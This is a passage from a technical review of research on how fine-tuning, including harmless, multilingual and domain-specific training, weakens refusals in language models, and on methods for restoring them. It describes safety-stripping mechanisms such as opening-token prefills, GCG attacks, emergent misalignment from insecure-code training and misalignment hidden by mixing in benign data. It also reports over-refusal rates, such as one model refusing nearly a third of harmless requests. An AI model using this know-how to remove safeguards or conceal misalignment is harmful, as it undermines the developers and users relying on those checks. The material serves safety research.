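These ratios can exaggerate the difference, because most models started with lower compliance rates outside English. Gemma 3 1B complied with 2.5 times as many Hindi requests after Hindi training and 2.2 times as many English requests after English training, but its compliance rate rose by 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English.

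In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language rose more for languages with more online text, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. These models may write more coherent answers in those languages, including harmful ones. The team found no significant relationship in the other four models.

Hawkins and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activations for 44 harmful and 44 harmless requests, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction that separates the two kinds of request. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted this direction and compared the shift with the change in compliance on English requests.

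In both Llama models, the smallest shifts went with the largest rises in harmful compliance, but in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small shifts went with more refusals. In all four models, larger shifts went with compliance closer to the original rate. English training produced the largest shift in five of the six models, yet it often changed compliance the least.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a small shift leaves a model in an uncertain state, in which some model families comply and others refuse. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. They compared only nine training languages for each model, the smallest Gemma and Qwen models showed no consistent pattern, and a correlation cannot show that the shift caused the change in behaviour. Developers can at least conclude that a small internal change does not guarantee a small change in refusals.

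### Training settings, model size and translation

The size of the effect depends partly on the training settings. Hawkins and colleagues set LoRA's scaling ratio, α/r, to 8 so that 1,000 examples would change the models enough to reveal risks. The more common combination of α = 32 and rank 16 gives a ratio of 2.

Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of English requests before Portuguese training, 36.8% after training at a ratio of 2, and 72.0% after training at a ratio of 8. The gentler setting did not always help. The Hindi-trained version complied with 43.3% of Hindi requests at a ratio of 2 and 42.0% at a ratio of 8.

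Longer training did not steadily increase the models' compliance with harmful requests. Three passes over the data gave much the same English results as one. After five passes, compliance often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. A very low compliance rate after heavy training may therefore mean that the model is broken.

All six models are small, and larger ones may lose less of their tendency to refuse. Hawkins and colleagues ran a limited check on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, using English and Hindi data and the gentler setting. After training, Llama again complied with more harmful English requests, and the Qwen models generally complied with fewer. The difference between families therefore seems to extend to larger models, but the amplification may not, because Llama's compliance with English requests rose more after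 English training than after Hindi training.

Translation errors could have affected both the training data and the judging. Native speakers reviewed a tenth of the training examples and rated 17% of the Irish ones inaccurate, but at most 2% in any other language. They also checked the translation model's English versions of 100 answers per language, which were used for judging. Between 91% and 99% of these translations were accurate in six languages, but only 74% were in Irish and Tagalog.

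Hawkins and colleagues argue that even a rough translation usually shows whether a model complied. That is probably true of a plain refusal, but less so of a vague or partly helpful answer. The fourfold rise in Portuguese is unlikely to be a translation error, since 94% of the checked Portuguese answers were accurately translated. The Irish and Tagalog results are less certain.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, that harmless training on new or even invented languages has also weakened refusals.

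### English results do not predict other languages

Refusals differ between languages even before anyone specialises a model. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a test in 60 languages from 200 HarmBench requests. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the researchers had a model replace the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks and translate the rest. The model then filled the blanks with harmful terms, harmless terms or local references, such as the name of an extremist group in that country.

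| Model | Harmful compliance, English originals | Harmful compliance, translated requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo refused every harmful request in English but complied with about one in seven after translation. Llama, by contrast, was most vulnerable in English. GPT-OSS was safe in almost every language, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. That figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, often finding that the supposedly harmless versions still read as harmful.

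Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight models, and seven complied less often with requests that contained local references than with plain translations. Some localised requests still succeeded where the translations had failed, so a test that uses only translations will miss some problems.

English has a more consistent advantage over African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared prompts in ten African languages with their English translations and found that models refused unsafe prompts more often in English.

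### What to test, and in which languages

A team adapting a model to Basque needs to compare the original and adapted models on the same requests in at least Basque and English. Testing in Spanish also makes sense, since most Basque speakers use it too and Sainz and colleagues found losses of ability there. With SORRY-Bench's 440 requests, two models and three languages, one round produces 2,640 answers. An automatic judge can handle that many, though running several seeds would multiply the number.

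A refusal test needs both harmless and harmful requests in each language, and native speakers have to review both sets. They can also add cases that an English benchmark would never contain. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites a study in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. Where users switch languages mid-sentence, the test can include requests that do the same. The review reports that older GPT models often failed to refuse harmful requests written this way.

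The judge needs a separate label for confused or off-topic answers, because otherwise a model that understands no Basque will look safe. The team can check comprehension by asking the model harmless questions on the same topics and seeing whether the answers make sense. It can also record the language of each reply, since an answer in the wrong language could mislead a judge or a translation program. Chen and Lee found that the original Llama 3 answered 90% of their Chinese prompts in English. Native speakers can read a sample of the original answers so that the results do not rest entirely on machine translation.

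These labels help to show what went wrong. If harmful compliance rises only in Basque while confused answers become rarer, the model has probably learned to understand requests that it never reliably refused. The developer then needs to teach it to refuse them in Basque. If compliance also rises in English, a language the model already understood, the training has probably weakened its existing refusals.

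## Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful can make a model answer more harmful requests. Much of the research on this effect builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the 2023 study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass on either Alpaca or Dolly, two general instruction datasets. They also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss pictures.

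They then sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
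| | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The system prompt was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the rise. Malware was among the categories that consistently got worse.

Fraser and colleagues later found a rise with every random seed they tried, though they may have started from base models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on only 100 Alpaca examples. Harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B.

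The training was harsh enough to lower Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples, the score fell to 28.0%, close to random guessing. But Qwen lost less than 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples, so a model can lose most of its refusals while keeping most of its knowledge.

Harmless training data does not always weaken refusals. With LoRA and 100 examples, Llama and Qwen each complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, although with 5,000 examples the rates reached 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. In the multilingual experiments by Hawkins and colleagues, some models complied less often after harmless training.

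### The first words of an answer

A model may refuse mainly because its training changed how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model that never learned to refuse tends to continue those words with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

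The chat and base models gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a harmful answer, but differed much less on later tokens. Safety training had apparently done little to change what the model would write once it had begun a harmful answer.

Harmless examples teach a model to begin its responses helpfully. If this is why refusals weaken, fine-tuning should change the first tokens of a response most, and starting the response with the opening words of a refusal should restore refusals. Qi and colleagues found that the first tokens did change most, but in a model trained on harmful examples.

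Guo and colleagues tested two Llama models that had received extra safety training and then training on harmless data. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut compliance with harmful requests from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model given about 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one given 256. They conclude that the models still represent what is harmful. But such openings also reduce compliance in base models, which have had no refusal training, so the result cannot show that any refusal training survived.

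The training method affects how far into an answer refusal training still suppresses unsafe text. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference optimisation that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

### A few internal directions

Another explanation concerns the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads. Thousands of numbers together define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and research since 2024 has linked refusal to a few directions in that space. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that fine-tuning for other tasks disturbs these directions. They measure the disturbance as

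interference = size of the change along the refusal directions / size of the whole change.

If this explanation is right, refusals should weaken as interference grows. This happened in Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful requests also activated the original refusal directions less, and those directions moved. However, the main test used ten harmful training examples, and because the changes occurred together, we cannot tell which one caused the others.

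Guo and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after training on harmless data. At each layer, they converted the activations into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a helpful answer. In the original model, the refusal words scored higher in the late layers. After training on 100 harmless examples, the refusal words' scores still rose, but the helpful words' scores rose earlier and higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process sound, which still detected harm but refused less.

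Guo and colleagues also copied the activations of one layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words, which is unsurprising because the model computes its next token directly from that layer. Copying earlier layers restored less, which suggests that the late layers account for much of the change.

They also found that small weight changes in the last layer affected refusals far more after the harmless training. Their measure of this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They think this increase is how the training weakens refusals, but it could equally be a result of the weakening. The measure depends on how steeply the probability of a refusal changes with the weights, so it is low while a model is almost certain to refuse.

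The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, found that larger internal shifts often went with smaller changes in compliance.

### Safety and ability share the same weights

If some directions in a model's weights affected only refusals, a developer could remove those directions from every update without losing the update's other effects. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. Then they fine-tuned the models further and kept or removed the parts of the new updates that lay along those directions.

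The directions strongly influenced behaviour in general, not just safety. Compared with random parts of the update of the same size, the parts along these directions improved mathematics more after mathematics training and increased harm more after harmful training.

The team then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised mathematical accuracy from 74% to 81% and the average harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. One filtered update lost 6 of the 7 points gained in mathematics but only just over half of the increase in harmfulness, leaving a score of 1.60.

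These results do not rule out refusal directions. A direction can control refusals and also serve other purposes, in which case filtering it out would harm both. The comparison of activations also focused on the dominant patterns, so it could have missed a direction that accounts for little of the variation.

### Learning to comply

Every example in a typical instruction dataset pairs a request with an answer that fulfils it. A model trained only on such examples might learn to fulfil any request, including harmful ones. If so, adding examples of refusals to the data should prevent the model's refusals from weakening.

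The 2023 study tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca. The share of highly harmful answers was about 20% to 22%, compared with 31.8% without the safety examples and 5.5% before any fine-tuning. A lack of refusals in the training data may therefore explain part of the loss of safety, but adding these examples did not prevent the rest.

This explanation also implies that any consistently helpful answers should do similar damage. Yet Fraser and colleagues found far less damage when a model was trained on its own answers to the same harmless questions. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model already gives its own answers a high probability and so learns little from them. A better test would use answers to which the model gives equally low probability, half fulfilling a harmless request and half declining it for some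 harmless reason.

### Forgetting an unused skill

Refusals may fade because the new data contains no examples of them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) mentions a related idea called elasticity, in which a model quickly reverts towards its behaviour before safety training because pretraining used so much more data.

Refusal seems to fade faster than other skills. Guo and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on science questions and then on 100 Alpaca examples. Science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% in Llama and from 96.1% to 91.4% in Qwen, much less than refusals did.

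That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because forgetting tends to affect written answers more than multiple-choice scores, and a small change in the probability of the first word can turn a refusal into a full answer. It would be fairer to teach the model both refusals and a harmless writing habit, such as opening every cooking answer with a fixed sentence, using the same number of examples for each, and then compare the two.

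Refusals also return quickly. In the models with extra safety training, training on 100 harmless examples raised harmful compliance, and ten safety examples then brought it back to 0%. These models had therefore probably not lost everything that supports refusal, which fits the earlier finding that a behaviour can disappear before the representations behind it do.

These explanations can all be partly true. Forgetting is a general description of the loss, and the work on first words and late layers explains how it happens. The evidence seems strongest for a change near the start of the answer, but it is less clear which features of harmless data cause that change.

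### What the theory of Chen and colleagues proves

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse what happens when a developer adds safety data to the fine-tuning mixture. The original safety data is often secret, so the developer uses a substitute for replay and minimises

task loss + λ × loss on the substitute safety data.

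The "safety gap" is the difference between the model's loss on the original safety data and the lowest loss possible. In outline, the theory shows that this gap is at most

a/λ + b × difference in requests + c × difference in answers,

where a, b and c are constants and both differences are between the original safety data and the substitute. A substitute that closely resembles the original therefore gives a stronger guarantee.

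A second bound covers the task. The gap in task performance is at most

λ × Σ (frequency of the request in the safety data × disagreement between the answers),

summed over the requests that appear in both the safety data and the task data. Suppose these make up 10% of the safety data, and that the safety data refuses them 90% of the time while the task data refuses them 10% of the time. If we count only whether an answer refuses, the standard measure of disagreement between the two is 1.76. With λ at 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × 0.10 × 1.76, or about 0.09. With no shared requests, it is zero.

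The proof assumes that the model can represent all the desired answers exactly, that no answer becomes arbitrarily unlikely, and that training finds the best possible weights. Such a model could answer one request and refuse a slightly different one without conflict. Real models generalise between similar requests, which the theory leaves out. It also gives no guarantee when a developer adds no safety data, because λ is then zero and the first bound becomes infinite. The theory therefore does not explain the 2023 results.

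Chen and colleagues also analyse a method that uses no safety data but limits how far the weights can move. The safety gap can then grow by at most the allowed distance multiplied by the steepness of the safety loss near the starting weights.

The theory was tested on Llama 2 7B, but the experiments used Orca, a general instruction dataset, in place of real safety data, and measured losses rather than refusals. Task performance fell least with code data, which overlaps little with Orca. Limiting how far the weights could move kept the model closer to its original training, but it learned less of the new task.

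Overlap between safety and security datasets is a practical problem. A request for exploit code may come with a refusal in the safety data and a full answer in the security data. If the wording is the same, the model cannot match both responses, so the developer has to choose one or add context that distinguishes the two cases.

### Insecure code and the teaching control

Some narrow training data makes a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions, which is a broader effect than weakening refusals. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the 2025 team fine-tuned models on programming requests and answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous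 medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the dataset had 6,000 examples. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley's team had chosen in advance.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls, neither of which made the models broadly harmful. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users explicitly ask for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Supplying examples to a teacher does not seem malicious, but hiding flaws in a user's code does, and the models may have learned that implied character along with the code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related explanation by Wang and colleagues, who argue that becoming generally harmful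 is a more stable, lower-loss solution than learning one narrow exception.

Emergent misalignment is real but varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it with both random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found it in four large models. Size may not be the only factor, since *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights was among the most affected in the original study.

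Later tests made the result of the teaching control less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions as requests for class material, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports some misalignment when a system prompt merely mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

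In Nadaf's tests of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the control, a teaching version of the insecure code, was no safer. It led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary insecure code. With rates this low, the difference may be due to chance, but the control clearly does not protect every model.

### Vulnerable code in security data

Security datasets often contain vulnerable code, and the risk depends on where it appears in each example. When a model is asked to judge whether a function is vulnerable, the code is in the request and the answer is a verdict, so supervised fine-tuning does not train the model to write vulnerable code. The risk is greater when the answer contains insecure code that the user did not ask for. CyberLLMInstruct, which includes malicious material, may be closer to this case.

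A developer who needs insecure code in the training answers can state the code's purpose in each request. Having the answer name the flaw and show the fix also seems sensible, although the teaching control changed only the requests. Stating a purpose does not stop the model from learning to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* found that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original.

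Mixing harmless data into the training set can hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%.

Training on insecure code is probably less risky for an 8-billion-parameter security model than for these larger models. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became more misaligned, including the small ones. Part of that increase reflects overlap between the advice and the test's questions about harm. Even so, training a small model on reckless security advice may be more dangerous than training it on insecure code.

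A refusal test can miss this kind of damage because it contains only harmful requests. The developer also needs to ask the model ordinary questions about money, relationships or history, both in plain language and in the formats of the training data, such as code templates and requests for teaching material.

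## Keeping or restoring safe behaviour

A developer who wants a specialised model to keep refusing harmful requests can change the training, edit the finished weights, or leave the weights alone and steer the model's answers with a second model. All of these can raise a refusal score while making the model worse at its specialised tasks.

### Four strategies on the same models

Paramkusham compared ordinary specialisation with three ways of protecting refusals. The experiments covered medicine, law and finance, and used three models with between 1.1 and 2.6 billion weights: TinyLlama 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Each field had an ordinary training set and a perturbed one, in which about 60% of the examples began with a misleading statement. Testing all four strategies on every combination of model and training set, with three random seeds each, took 216 runs.

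Ordinary specialisation consisted of three passes over up to 15,000 examples with LoRA. Each model then received 200 plain HarmBench requests, and a program counted an answer as compliance if its first 600 characters contained no refusal phrase. TinyLlama refused nothing even before training, so its compliance could not rise. In the other two models, harmful compliance rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, field and data. The average rise was 3.3 percentage points. The largest was in Gemma, from 1.5% to 11.8% after ordinary medical training. Perturbing the data made no consistent difference.

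The first version of the study had reported a much larger rise in Llama's harmful compliance after training on legal text, from 13.0% to 70.2%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" with a straight apostrophe. The legal model often wrote a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as compliance. When Paramkusham converted the apostrophes and rescored the saved answers, the rise was only from 8.5% to 10.2%. The revised paper of September 2026 can still mislead readers, because it prints the old conclusion, with the old numbers, after the corrected one.

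All three protective strategies used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of pairs of assistant answers in which people marked the one they preferred. The table shows how each strategy changed harmful compliance in Gemma and Llama, compared with ordinary specialisation.

| Strategy | Safety data | Average change | Largest rise in one combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 5,000 pairs | −0.1 points | 1.3 points |
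| Safety replay | Up to 5,000 preferred answers | +9.6 points | 44.7 points |
| Merging in a safety update | 10,000 preferred answers | +1.3 points | 5.8 points |

None of them lowered harmful compliance on average by more than a rounding error, and replay made it clearly worse.

### Safety examples in the training data

Replay takes little extra computing time, since it only adds examples to a training run the developer is doing anyway. Its harmful effect here is surprising enough to need an explanation. The effect also varied widely between seeds. Three Gemma models trained with replay on the same finance data complied with 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of the harmful requests.

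Few of the replayed answers were refusals. People had preferred them to the alternatives, often because they were helpful replies to harmless questions. Paramkusham also trained each model on 10,000 of these answers with no data from the specialist field. Gemma's harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 24.5% and Llama's from 8.5% to 10.5%, while TinyLlama's fell from 100% to 88.0%. TinyLlama could learn something from the few refusals in the collection because it had refused nothing before. Gemma already refused nearly every harmful request, so it mainly learned from them to answer.

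The replay runs also used more than four times as many legal and finance examples as ordinary specialisation, so some of the damage could come from heavier specialisation. That can't explain the largest rise, in Gemma after medical training, because the medical examples were the same in both cases. Replayed answers made up 30% of the medical mixture, compared with about 7% in the other fields. However, the medical replay runs also made nearly three times as many weight updates, so the content of the answers is the main suspected cause, but the extra updates may have contributed.

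In earlier studies where safety data helped, the data contained actual refusals. These refusals only partly protected GPT-3.5 Turbo in the study by Qi and colleagues, while ten examples were enough in the study by Guo and colleagues, whose models had already received extra safety training. The theory by Chen and colleagues also implies that safety data works better when it resembles the original.

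A developer can learn a lot by reading a hundred of the "safety" examples and counting the refusals. The starting model's own behaviour may be a good substitute for the secret original data. The developer sends it harmful requests, keeps the clear refusals, and mixes them into the specialised training data. The mix also needs similar-sounding legitimate requests with full answers, or the specialised model may learn to refuse anything that mentions an exploit. Paramkusham's tests would not have caught this because they did not measure over-refusal.

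### Updates that avoid the refusal directions

RefusalGuard, the method proposed by Asif and Amiri, protects refusals through the training objective and needs no safety examples in the training data. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to the activations at selected layers. Beforehand, it uses the original model to find a few directions at each layer that are linked to refusal. During training, it penalises the part of each edit that lies along those directions:

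loss = task loss + λ × (size of the edit along the refusal directions)².

If an edit moves an activation by 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units along an unrelated one, the penalty is λ × 9. The 4-unit movement adds no penalty, so the model can use it to learn the task.

Asif and Amiri trained Llama 3.1 8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and then sent it harmful requests from three collections. The last three columns show harmful compliance.

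| Training method | MedQA accuracy | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, without protection | 79.2% | 35.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| RefusalGuard | 77.5% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 4.5% |

LoRA, the only unprotected baseline in the medical experiment, lacks RefusalGuard's penalty but also changes weights instead of activations, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. A separate test on the same model does, by varying the penalty's strength, λ. With λ at 0, training the activation edits raised harmful compliance from 7% to 41%. With λ at 0.1 it rose to 12%, and at 0.5 it stayed at 7%. The task score was 78.1% without the penalty, 77.2% at 0.1 and 74.9% at 0.5. The penalty seems to provide the protection, with a modest loss in task performance.

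In the medical experiment, the harmfulness ratings on AdvBench are hard to reconcile with the refusal rate. RefusalGuard's answers were counted as refusals 96% of the time, yet 24% of its answers received the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating, which a refusal should not earn. RefusalGuard reduced the share of answers rated this harmful from 42% to 24%, a much smaller improvement than the fall in compliance from 35% to 4%. The size of the benefit is uncertain until someone repeats the experiment with human readers.

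The loss of skill can also be larger. When Asif and Amiri trained Llama on ten harmful examples as a stress test, it scored 67.0% on school mathematics with RefusalGuard and 76.0% with LoRA. They did not test over-refusal in any of these experiments.

This method is risky in cybersecurity. If the prompts used to find the refusal directions include requests for exploits, those directions may overlap with the ones the model uses whenever it discusses exploits. The penalty would then limit some of the learning the team wants.

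### Preference optimisation and merging

DPO can run after specialisation. In Paramkusham's runs it had no effect because the model learned almost nothing from it. The loss stayed at about 0.69, the value for no preference either way, and the model ranked only 51.5% of the pairs correctly. Training consisted of one pass over 5,000 pairs at a very low learning rate, and the pairs came from all of HH-RLHF instead of its harmlessness subset. The neutral result is therefore weak evidence about whether DPO can restore refusals.

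Badly matched preference pairs can also harm a model, as general pairs may have done to MiST-8B. In useful pairs for a security model, the preferred response would be a refusal when the request is clearly harmful and a full answer when it is legitimate. Analysts would have to write or check these pairs, which is likely to cost more than the training. The loss after the first hundred steps shows whether the model is learning anything from them.

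Merging avoids a second round of training on the specialised model. The developer trains a safety update separately, starting from the original model, and adds part of it to the field update:

merged weights = original weights + field update + 0.5 × safety update.

Adding the safety update takes seconds on an ordinary processor. In Paramkusham's study, it raised harmful compliance by 3.6 points in Gemma and lowered it by 1.0 in Llama. It also lowered Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by another 3.8 points. The safety update came from the same kind of answers as the replay data and had the same weakness, so merging could probably work better with real refusals.

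A small programming choice changed the result more than the method itself did. Paramkusham's first version added LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, separately before multiplying them:

(B_field + 0.5 B_safety)(A_field + 0.5 A_safety) = B_field A_field + 0.25 B_safety A_safety + 0.5 (B_field A_safety + B_safety A_field).

The faulty version of the sum gave the safety update a quarter of its weight instead of half, added two cross products that neither training run had learned, and left out some of the safety update's layers. It raised harmful compliance by 9.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the correct sum.

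### Repairing the weights without retraining

Another repair uses the refusal direction that a model had before specialisation. The developer finds this direction by comparing the original model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, and can then edit the specialised model's weights so that harmful prompts push its activations further in that direction.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, call their version SPECTRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

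W + α r rᵀ P W,

where r is the refusal direction and α sets the strength. P keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active when the specialised model processes harmful prompts. If the layer's output was h, it becomes h + βr, where β = α rᵀPh. For a harmless prompt, β should be close to zero and the output should hardly change.

SPECTRA was tested on five public models. The table shows each model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from its own field, and the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a request.

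| Specialised model | Harmful requests in the field | GCG attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

On the 142 requests in the finance test, the repair reduced the number of harmful answers from 102 to 10 in Gemma but only from 12 to 10 in Llama. Neither medical model's accuracy changed on two medical tests, but the Gemma finance model's score on a reading test fell from 91.0% to 86.0%. Chhabra and colleagues chose the strength and the size of P separately for each model, so a developer with a new model would need to do the same.

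Over-refusal barely increased. On 1,000 Alpaca instructions, false refusals rose by at most 1.3 points, compared with 11 to 19 points for SafeMERGE, a method that merges selected layers. But Alpaca instructions rarely sound dangerous, so they can't show whether a security model would still explain how a piece of malware hides.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran a test closer to that question. Their patch, SDA, also adds a multiple of v vᵀW to each chosen matrix, but without the filter P. Here v is a safety direction from the original model. Finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics processor. The same patch then works on any model derived from the original, and the operator can remove it.

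They scored the patched models on harmful requests, requests for help with cyberattacks, harmless requests that sound suspicious (including CyberSecEval's over-refusal test), and general knowledge and reasoning. Higher scores are better throughout. The table also includes RESTA, which trains a copy of the original model to be unsafe, subtracts the copy's weights from the original's, and adds half of the difference to the specialised model.

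| Models | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight derived from Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| The same, with RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| The same, with SDA | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
| Four derived from Qwen3.5 27B | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| The same, with SDA | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 |

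SDA made the larger models safer but lowered their performance on harmless requests by 7.6 points. Merging with RESTA caused no such drop in the small models, though it protected them slightly less.

These scores are rough. By this measure, even Meta's own Llama 3.2 1B accepts only 27.4% of the harmless requests, which seems too low. All three model judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers, and using a single judge could make a gain in safety look like a loss.

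This kind of repair can make models refuse harmless requests. One way of calculating the direction raised the cyberattack score of four small Qwen models from 60.1 to 86.8, which would make it the best choice by that score alone. But their score on harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6, meaning they refused almost everything.

The patch can also be unnecessary. CyberXP_Agent, a public security model derived from Llama 3.2 1B, already scored 16.2 points higher than Meta's model on cyberattack requests and 10.3 points higher on harmless ones. SDA therefore had little to repair, and it lowered the model's average over the four scores by 1.1 points. However, the model's low general ability may explain some of its apparent safety.

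### Steering the model with an aligned one

Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) leave the specialised model's weights unchanged. Their method, AlignBeam, combines the specialised model's predictions with those of a small aligned model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for the first six tokens of an answer. The specialised model then continues alone. The method relies on the finding that a refusal depends heavily on its opening words.

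The two models usually have different tokenizers, so their probabilities do not refer to the same tokens. AlignBeam takes the aligned model's 50 most probable next tokens, converts each to text, and looks up that text in the specialised model's vocabulary. When it finds a single matching token, it calculates

mixed score = α × aligned model's probability + (1 − α) × specialised model's probability,

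with α normally at 0.5. Between different model families, about 12% of the tokens have no single match, and the default version drops them. It then rescales the remaining scores so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the aligned model gives "I" a probability of 0.80 and "Sure" 0.02, while the specialised model gives them 0.10 and 0.60. The mixed scores are 0.45 and 0.31, so the answer is now more likely to begin with "I", perhaps followed by "cannot", than with "Sure". By default, AlignBeam starts three answers this way and the specialised model finishes them. The small model then picks the safest answer.

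| Refusal rate | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance model | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |

AlignBeam worked well on direct requests but hardly at all on WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests in longer stories. The finance model's fall is partly due to how the answers were worded, since a separate judge rated 43.2% of them safe before and 41.4% after.

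The default version takes about five times as long to answer. With a general Llama 3.1 8B base model, it needed 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. The second model also uses about 6 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. A version that starts only one answer runs at about half normal speed and keeps roughly 80% of the gain.

Chawla and colleagues found that steering raised this Llama model's refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 10% to 26%. A much simpler method, which begins every answer with a fixed refusal phrase, did about as well, reaching 82.0% on HarmBench compared with AlignBeam's 79.6% and refusing 29% of the harmless requests. The second model therefore adds less than it appears to from the table.

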